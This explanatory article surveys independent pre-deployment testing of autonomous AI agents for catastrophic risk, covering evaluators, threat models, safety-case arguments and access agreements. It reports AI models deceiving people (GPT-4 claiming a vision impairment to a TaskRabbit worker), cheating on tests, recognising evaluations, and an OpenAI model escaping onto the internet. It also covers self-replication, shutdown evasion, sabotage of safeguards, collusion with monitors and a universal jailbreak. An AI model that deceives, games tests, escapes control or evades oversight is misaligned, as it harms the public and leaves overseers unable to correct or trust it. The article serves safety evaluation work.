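# Independent pre-deployment evaluation of autonomous AI systems for catastrophic risk: methods, scope and what it can establish

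## What independent pre-deployment evaluation is and how it began

Independent pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of an AI model, before its release, by a body outside the company that built it. Evaluators concerned with catastrophic risk test whether the model could cause a disaster or help someone else cause one. Since 2023, much of this work has concerned models that act on their own over many steps. The practice is young, and government institutes, nonprofit groups and a few commercial firms do it mostly under voluntary agreements with developers. Early on, the UK government's AI Security Institute, one of the largest evaluators, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too immature for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

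### Agents, catastrophes and deployment

A chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Since a model by itself only produces text, some other program has to turn the text into actions, and that program is the scaffold: the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. (Some developers say "harness" instead.)

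Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe a simple scaffold that sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes its next action. The scaffold carries out that action on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), adds the action and its result to the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the agent returns an answer or gets stuck. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and the same model may do more with a better scaffold. For this reason, Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a model.

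Definitions of catastrophe differ somewhat. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes it as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as summarised in *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also required that the AI model directly cause the damage and that the damage would not have happened without it. This added condition probably matters more to an evaluator than the tenfold gap in deaths, because the evaluator must compare what people can do with the model to what they could already do with a search engine and a library.

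Shevlane and colleagues considered only two ways a model could lead to disaster: misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm, and misalignment, in which the model pursues goals its developer did not intend. They left out accidents caused by a model's incompetence, which ordinary accuracy tests can catch, and harms that depend mainly on how society reacts to AI, which testing a model reveals little about.

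Shevlane and colleagues used "deployment" to mean making a model available for use, for instance in a product. But developers also use new models inside their own companies, often before any public release, which is called internal deployment. "Pre-deployment" usually means "before public release", so a developer may already be using a model internally when it is tested.

An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer, private or governmental, that tests the model or reviews the developer's case for its safety. Developers also run their own tests, which Shevlane and colleagues considered irreplaceable because a company's staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders. The argument for outside evaluation is that a company has a stake in the results. The AI Security Institute notes that a conflict of interest can also affect the choice of which risks to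 test. In a paper on auditing, Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. In one test, Kinniment and colleagues told an agent built on GPT-4 to obtain a student's university password with a deceptive email. The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails. The agent refused ten times. Each time, a human overseer rewrote the refusal and let the agent continue, typically replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan. Overriding refusals would make no sense in a test of good behaviour, but it is reasonable in a test of ability because a criminal who got hold of the model could train the refusals away.

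A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when left to choose. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities or hold back its release. A model that tends to protect itself might have answered badly on purpose. GPT-5.5 answered correctly, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because in 52% of those samples Apollo found signs in the model's written reasoning that it had recognised that its alignment was being tested.

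Safeguards are the filters, monitors and other protections a developer uses to prevent misuse of a model. Evaluators test them by trying to bypass them. Experts at the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking requests and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

Capability is logically the first thing to evaluate. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. A model's propensities and safeguards matter little for catastrophic risk until it has such capabilities, but then the whole case for release depends on those propensities and safeguards. Of these three subjects, propensity is the least settled. OpenAI's playbook gives detailed advice on testing capabilities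 and safeguards but leaves open how outsiders should evaluate propensity.

### Who does the testing

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit research group, mostly tests autonomy, meaning how long and difficult a task an agent can complete alone. It is particularly interested in software and AI research, because an AI that speeds up AI research could leave people less time to react. METR accepts free access to developers' models but no payment for its evaluations.

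The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the broadest scope of the main evaluators. Its staff test whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons or break into computer systems, whether agents can act in ways that limit human oversight, how well safeguards hold, and how AI affects people and society. As a government body, it can also use national-security expertise to design tests.

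Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and focuses on national security. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Its position has since become less certain. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

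Among the specialist evaluators, Apollo Research tests models for deception, including scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of their own) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Irregular tests hacking ability, and SecureBio tests knowledge of virology that could help someone make a biological weapon. General contractors also evaluate AI systems for clients, and Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, names the defence contractor Booz Allen as an example. She also reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the established safety groups are too close to the companies they test.

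### From GPT-4 to whole companies

The field's best-known early assessment dates from March 2023. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions of it to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team, which also tested Anthropic's Claude in the same period, wanted to know whether a model could replicate by gathering resources and keeping copies of itself running without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the set-up. ARC put GPT-4 into a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team then investigated whether this program could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop when run on a rented server with a little money and an account for buying more use of a language model.

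In one famous episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The episode shows skill at a single step, but ARC found the model ineffective at the whole task.

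Even that conclusion was qualified, because ARC had only limited access to the model. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had access to the final version, which had a longer memory and solved some problems better. According to the technical report, a reliable judgement of the released model would require both fine-tuning and testing the final version. Evaluators still struggle to get enough access.

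Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, made the general case for such testing. They argued that general-purpose models pick up abilities that nobody set out to give them, and that some of these could be dangerous. Existing tests measured things like bias, truthfulness and toxicity, and very few dealt with harm on an extreme scale. They listed nine dangerous capabilities to look for, including hacking, manipulation, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. They urged developers to test for these during training and both before and after release, and to use the results in deciding whether to continue training and whether to release the model. They also wanted outside auditors, but acknowledged that there were too few.

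Kinniment and colleagues then published the first proper set of replication tasks, which ARC Evals called a pilot study. They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a model's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change strategy when a plan fails. They left escape from the developer's servers out of the definition because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if someone stole the model.

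The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out the phishing attack and retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. All were meant to be easier than replication in the real world, so an agent that fails many of them is probably far from being able to replicate. Four agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude, attempted every task, for 48 runs in all, and completed only the easiest tasks. In one phishing run, the agent took more than a hundred actions and wrote a personalised email, but it had researched a different person with the same name.

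The researchers wrote that the finding gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, or even about existing models after further training. Their caution was sensible, as by 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about six hours, after excluding successes obtained by cheating. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The 2023 results are now of interest mainly for their method.

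Governments became involved in November 2023, when the UK AI Safety Institute began building its testing team. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025. Its testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

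Meanwhile, the work spread to more subjects and methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the outside tests the company arranged for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which covered long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. For gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI's own staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and outsiders reviewed the methods and results, because few organizations outside the large companies have the equipment to repeat such an experiment.

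METR's list of its published evaluation reports gives a rough measure of the growth. By late September 2026, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed 15 reports: one from 2023, three from 2024, nine from 2025 and two from 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement.

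The drop in 2026 probably reflects a change of approach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies rather than individual models. Participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a release is due. A test timed to the public launch comes too late if a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Pre-release tests still continue, and METR published one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

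### The steps of an assessment

Assessments differ, but most involve the same tasks, listed below in logical order. In practice, an evaluator may have only days or weeks with the model, so AISI designs its tests and even drafts its report before the model arrives. It also aims to start with quick automated tests and bring in more human experts if the early results look worrying.

1. The evaluator decides which harms to consider, works out what an AI would have to be able to do to bring each one about, and states the claim under test.
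2. Evaluator and developer agree on access: which version of the model, with or without safeguards, for how long, and what the evaluator may publish.
3. The evaluator builds tasks that stand in for the dangerous work without being dangerous themselves, and finds out how skilled people do on them.
4. The evaluator tries to draw out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes further training. This is elicitation.
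5. The evaluator runs the agent on the tasks, usually many times, and turns the scores into a measurement with a stated uncertainty.
6. Someone reads through the runs to check that the result is real. The model may have cheated, recognised the test, or underperformed on purpose.
7. Throughout the runs, the evaluator keeps the agent contained, so that a test of dangerous behaviour does not become an instance of it.
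8. The evaluator weighs the measurements together with other evidence, such as the state of the safeguards, and judges the risk.
9. The developer, and in some cases a government, decides what to do: release the model, strengthen its safeguards first, or hold it back.

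## Choosing the threats and the claims to be tested

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that yields a score. Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that benchmarks reveal little about danger, because most consist of short, self-contained problems such as multiple-choice questions, while risk depends on what an AI does in the real world. Scores are also hard to interpret. An evaluator who learns that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles still does not know whether it is safe to release, and would be in much the same doubt if it solved 40% or 80%.

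An assessment starts from a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that a model cannot keep itself running on rented servers without human help. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to get from such a claim to a test. "This model will not cause a catastrophe" is too vague to test, so the developer breaks it down into specific outcomes to rule out, such as an AI acquiring destructive power on its own. A red team (people who play the attacker) then lists strategies for bringing each outcome about. One strategy might be for the AI to earn money online and spend it on running more copies of itself. Finally, the red team designs safe proxy tasks that any model capable of the strategy should be able to do. For this strategy, a proxy task might be to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

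The claim also needs limits. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to specify where the model will operate, for how long, and what probability of catastrophe is acceptable (they give 0.1% as an example). METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made a claim about the next six months of OpenAI's development, assuming no algorithmic breakthrough or exceptional increase in computing power. Stating these assumptions lets readers see when the claim no longer applies.

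### Four threat models

A threat model describes how a harm would come about and what abilities the AI would need to cause it. METR's main worry is a takeover, in which AI systems disempower humanity. In 2025 it thought the necessary abilities were still far off, so it looked for precursors, developments that would make a takeover much more plausible.

One precursor is automated AI research. METR defined this as AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or that otherwise sets off rapid growth in capabilities. The danger is mostly indirect, since faster progress could cause or worsen many other risks if someone stole the resulting systems or handled them carelessly. A tenfold speedup would require agents whose work needs hardly any checking, because people who must spend a tenth of the usual time checking each piece of work cannot go more than ten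 times as fast.

A lot could go wrong before AI fully automates research. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) objected in its review that this argument left out the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

METR's other main precursor is rogue replication, in which an agent gets the resources it needs to run independently of people, keeps them, and evades attempts to shut it down. Once an AI can do this, it becomes much harder to say what else it might do, because an evaluator would have to consider years of running time and perhaps millions of copies. Kinniment and colleagues suggest that at that scale, even crude methods such as ransomware or paying people to commit crimes could do serious harm.

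In sabotage, the AI stays inside the company and undermines it. It might plant weaknesses in the code for safeguards, collude with an AI meant to monitor it, or tamper with the evidence about its own safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an explicit claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. This claim is hard to test because a sabotaged safeguard does no damage until someone needs it. METR covered sabotage in its report on GPT-5 but left most of it out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and thought that a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

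The list should also include autonomous cyberattack, in which an agent finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems with little or no human direction. Unlike sabotage, this does not require the model to have bad aims of its own, since a criminal can supply the goal. The ability to carry out cyberattacks also makes the other threats worse. A replicating agent could steal computers instead of renting them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, warns that a model able to break out of its restrictions could leave OpenAI unable to track any of the other dangers.

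### Rogue replication, taken apart

To test for rogue replication, an evaluator can split it into four abilities. The safe tests in this table come mostly from the 2023 pilot study by Kinniment and colleagues. ("Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

| Ability | What an evaluator can test safely | What the evaluator has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting money | Setting up a Bitcoin wallet; running a phishing attack on a consenting target | Whether the agent could earn enough, month after month, from real customers or victims |
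| Getting computers | Setting up a rented server, using an account the evaluator provides | Whether it could open its own accounts and get past fraud checks |
| Copying itself | Installing a freely available model on a new server and writing a scaffold for it | Whether it could do the same with its own weights |
| Surviving shutdown | Making a program restart after a crash | Whether it could hide from people who are trying to find it |

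The second row includes an account because early agents often failed to sign up for web services. If every task had begun with a sign-up form, nearly all the runs would have ended there. By providing the login details, Kinniment and colleagues could see how the agents handled later steps. However, a success shows only that the agent can use a server, and the evaluator must find out separately whether it could have obtained one.

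Copying is now the easiest of the four to test directly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 copied a freely available model onto another machine in 81% of attempts.

Surviving a shutdown attempt is much harder to test. In the pilot study, agents had to make sure that their scaffold would restart within five minutes if it stopped. For technical reasons the researchers gave them a dummy scaffold to work on, and one agent issued a command that would otherwise have killed its own process. But restarting after a crash is a small part of survival. An agent would also have to evade the police and the fraud departments of banks and hosting companies, and the only realistic test of that would be to release the agent and see whether anyone could catch it.

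METR therefore reasoned from what it could observe. It expected that to evade pursuers, agents would have to carry out much more complex operations, much more reliably, than they had in its tests. It also noted that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on test tasks. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR's inference was reasonable in 2025, but it depends on a gap between test and real-world performance that could shrink, so evaluators have to keep checking that gap.

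Because the pilot tasks were easier than replication, failure is much more informative than success. An agent that can set up one server with a borrowed account may still be far from replicating, but the evaluator can no longer use that task as evidence that the agent cannot replicate. An agent that lacks one of the four abilities cannot replicate alone, though a human accomplice might compensate, for instance by paying for the first server.

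### Unable, prevented or unwilling

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, or is in jail, or simply does not steal. These correspond to three kinds of safety argument, which they call inability, control and trustworthiness. (They add a fourth, deference, in which people rely on the word of a credible AI adviser, but someone would first have to show that the adviser was trustworthy.)

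In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The main evidence is that the model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them. The developer must also argue that the model will not gain the ability after release, through a better scaffold or further training, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers. Nobody can think of every strategy, so Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If the model fails even at much easier versions of a task, a modest improvement probably will not make it dangerous.

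A control argument is that safeguards would stop an AI from doing harm even if it would be dangerous without them. The evidence for this concerns the whole system around the model. The weights must be secure, because a thief could run the model without safeguards, and the restrictions must actually be in force. A red team then looks for the best way around the restrictions, assuming that the AI or its user is trying to do harm. If the red team fails, the strength of the argument depends on how capable the team was.

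A trustworthiness argument relies on good behaviour across a wide variety of tests, together with some reason to expect that behaviour to continue. Such a reason is hard to find, because a very rare input that no test included might set off terrible behaviour, or the model might be behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) remarked that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. When good behaviour could be a sign of concealment, it cannot establish that a model is trustworthy without evidence about the model's training and internal workings.

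Inability has been the most practical of these arguments, and it can be very strong when a model is weak. But it depends on models lacking abilities that developers are trying to build, and Clymer and colleagues gave it their lowest rating for how well it will hold up as models improve. They reasoned that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, could probably also earn enough online to keep copies of itself running.

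Control arguments face a similar problem as AI becomes more capable. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), once an AI is about as capable as human experts, it is difficult to claim that a human red team has found the best attack available to the AI. The remaining option is to argue that the AI is trustworthy, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that neither control nor trustworthiness arguments yet had well-established methods.

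Evaluators have begun to make this shift. In June 2026 METR still considered limited capability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than good alignment, though it expected alignment to matter more as models improved. Its more recent guidance on loss of control addresses trustworthiness and control. It covers whether a developer's training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, and whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. The inability argument may no longer hold for small-scale rogue activity, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge.

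### From a policy's threshold to a test question

Often the developer has already written down part of the claim. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks and describes capability thresholds as the levels at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. The evaluator then tests the claim that the model falls below a particular threshold.

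OpenAI defines two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

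This is specific enough to suggest an experiment. The evaluator could give an agent copies of well-defended software, offer no help, and count the working exploits it produced. But the evaluator would still have to decide how many systems count as "many", which ones are critical, how much time and money the agent may spend, and whether it must choose its own targets. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

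This problem arose in July 2026, when an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports one view that the Critical threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives deep control over an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied, in effect, that if such an incident was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain what would be.

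OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it tightened security without waiting for proof. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe, which seems the better rule when the wording is vague and a mistake could be disastrous.

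The threshold for AI self-improvement is harder still to apply. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time this would have taken in 2024 and that pace can continue for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that neither "generational" nor "several months" has a precise meaning, and that about three years' worth of progress could build up before a model was classed as Critical. The objection about delay applies only to the speed criterion, because a superhuman research agent would meet the threshold at once, but "superhuman" also needs a definition.

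The post proposes instead that developers halt when a model's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This threshold is clear, but nobody could reliably measure it with the tests of 2026. In June, METR considered even 270 hours, or about seven working weeks, far beyond the range of its tasks.

Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. These scores apply only to the documents. A company may be more careful in practice,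 but an outside evaluator can hold it only to its written policy.

Sometimes the developer has set no threshold. OpenAI listed replication and the undermining of safeguards as "Research Categories", areas it was still studying, and set no High or Critical level for either. METR therefore had to decide what would count as dangerous for two of its threat models.

### What usually falls outside the assessment

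Evaluators narrow the scope to make the work feasible. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not cover the model's alignment, its persuasiveness, its usefulness to people making weapons, or the effects of its widespread use in society. METR also acknowledged that a takeover could happen without either of its main precursors. Developers' policies are limited in scope too. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

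Slow loss of human control is probably the most important omission. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, without any single system having seized power. Automated research could contribute by leaving fewer people in AI development who could notice a problem. OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if the harm would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of control fits these criteria poorly because each step may look small and reversible. It is also hard to test, since the harm depends on what institutions do over several years and an evaluator has one model for a few weeks.

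Another gap is harms that arise when many systems interact, which a test of one agent cannot reveal. Some threats are missing because nobody has thought of them. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

Reviewers of a safety case may not notice that a danger is missing from it. As a partial remedy, Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", which sets out how the system could cause a catastrophe, and that a regulator consider both cases before deciding. They take the idea from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. They suggest that regulators pay for this work, so that at least as much expert effort goes into finding the dangers as into arguing that the system is safe.

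## Access, contracts and the evaluator's independence

To test a developer's claim, an evaluator needs access to the unreleased model, the training records and the staff who remember what went wrong, which only the developer can provide. The two sides therefore negotiate an agreement that limits both what the evaluator can find out and what it may tell the public. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. METR is unusual in describing its terms in its reports.

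### What an evaluator can be given

An evaluator needs the model version that the company will release, or one close to it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint through an API, which let it send text to the model and receive replies. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", and its published observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the summary came out. If a developer keeps training after the test, the results apply to the released model only if the later training changed little, and usually only the developer knows how much it changed.

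To test capability, evaluators also need a version of the model that does not refuse. A released model declines many dangerous requests and filters block others, so a low score may show only that the safeguards worked. The usual remedy is to provide a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the refusals, and to switch off the filters. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the ordinary one. Evaluators who have only the commercial product may also face request limits that leave them with too few runs for sound statistics, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

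Raw chain of thought, the model's unedited reasoning, helps an evaluator understand why the model failed a task. A model that wrote that it ought not to help was refusing, while one that tried hard and got lost probably reached the limit of its ability. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating.

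Some kinds of access let an evaluator see or change what is inside the model. Log-probabilities show how likely the model considered each possible next word, which can make measurements steadier. Activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, help a red team find more effective attacks. With fine-tuning, the evaluator can train away refusals or train the model for a particular dangerous task, as someone who stole the model might. Arguments that a model is incapable of something dangerous depend on fine-tuning, but ARC did not have that access for GPT-4, and it is missing from METR's list of what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol.

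Evaluators also increasingly rely on information from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drew primarily on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this material with its own tests. This reliance is partly because models have become too capable for evaluators' tests to measure. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. With GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating made METR's own measurement unreliable, so it relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities. Using this evidence is sensible, but an evaluator that relies on the developer's numbers still has to trust the developer for part of its conclusion.

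Internal documents can reveal what a company left out of its public account. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in that version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism that nobody outside the company could have made from the public text alone.

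Interviews with staff help explain the numbers by providing information that benchmark scores would not. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two of work, but now tried many more with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster progress.

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and, according to METR (2026), the same with Claude Opus 5.5. These periods are well short of the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most systemic risks, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. When time is short, evaluators tend to rely on tests they already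 have, though a new model may need new ones. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

### Access levels and assurance levels

The EU code requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. This may mean best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" processes, but the code does not specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

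| Level | Access to the model | Information | Term in the EU code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends requests and reads the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
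| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator has full access to the internals and can fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

On this reading, "best practice" is the weakest of the three. A developer could therefore comply with the code by giving an evaluator little more than early access to what customers get.

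Real engagements do not fit neatly into these levels, because a company can share a lot of information but give little access to the model, or the reverse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had black-box access with raw chain of thought, which is AL1, but received more than minimal information. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR saw a great deal of internal data but, according to Brinsa, neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models as part of that work, though it had tested an early Mythos 5.2 separately. A single label would hide these differences, so an evaluator's report is more useful if it describes model access, information and time separately, which Charnock and colleagues also treat as distinct.

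Brundage and colleagues classify audits by how much a reader still has to take on trust, rather than by what access the evaluator receives, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they take still less for granted and examine all relevant systems and internal processes. AAL-4 involves continuous checking, and the auditors can rule out that the company has deceived them in any way that matters.

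Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They think every frontier developer should meet at least that level, and that the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If they are right, no outside assessment available in 2026, even one with apparently good access, could rule out serious deception by the developer.

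### The terms of METR's engagements in 2026

METR worked under at least four sets of terms during 2026. The most ambitious engagement produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

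| Engagement | What METR received | The company's power over the text | What METR could say about that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March (METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) | The most capable internal models with raw chain of thought, and non-public information | No approval of the public report, but each company could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently | METR noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
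| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire | A confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to review and approve the post | METR disclosed the terms and said it had not changed its conclusions |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of API access | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft; METR signed off on the final text | METR disclosed the arrangement |
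| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use; interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether findings depended on it |

METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk in the GPT-5.6 Sol report that drew on non-public material. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. In practice, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential information and trade secrets, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But an informal understanding is least reliable when the evaluator finds something the company badly wants to keep quiet, so the evaluator needs a written right to publish.

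The arrangement for Opus 5.5 carries a different risk, because METR's summary appeared in Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026). METR wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic reported at the front of the card that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing had produced consistent findings. The word "consistent" is fair, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that an outsider had checked the threshold.

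METR had more editorial freedom in the Frontier Risk Report. Companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, not for approval. However, any company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew before the report was published with four. METR also admitted that the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not marked every removal.

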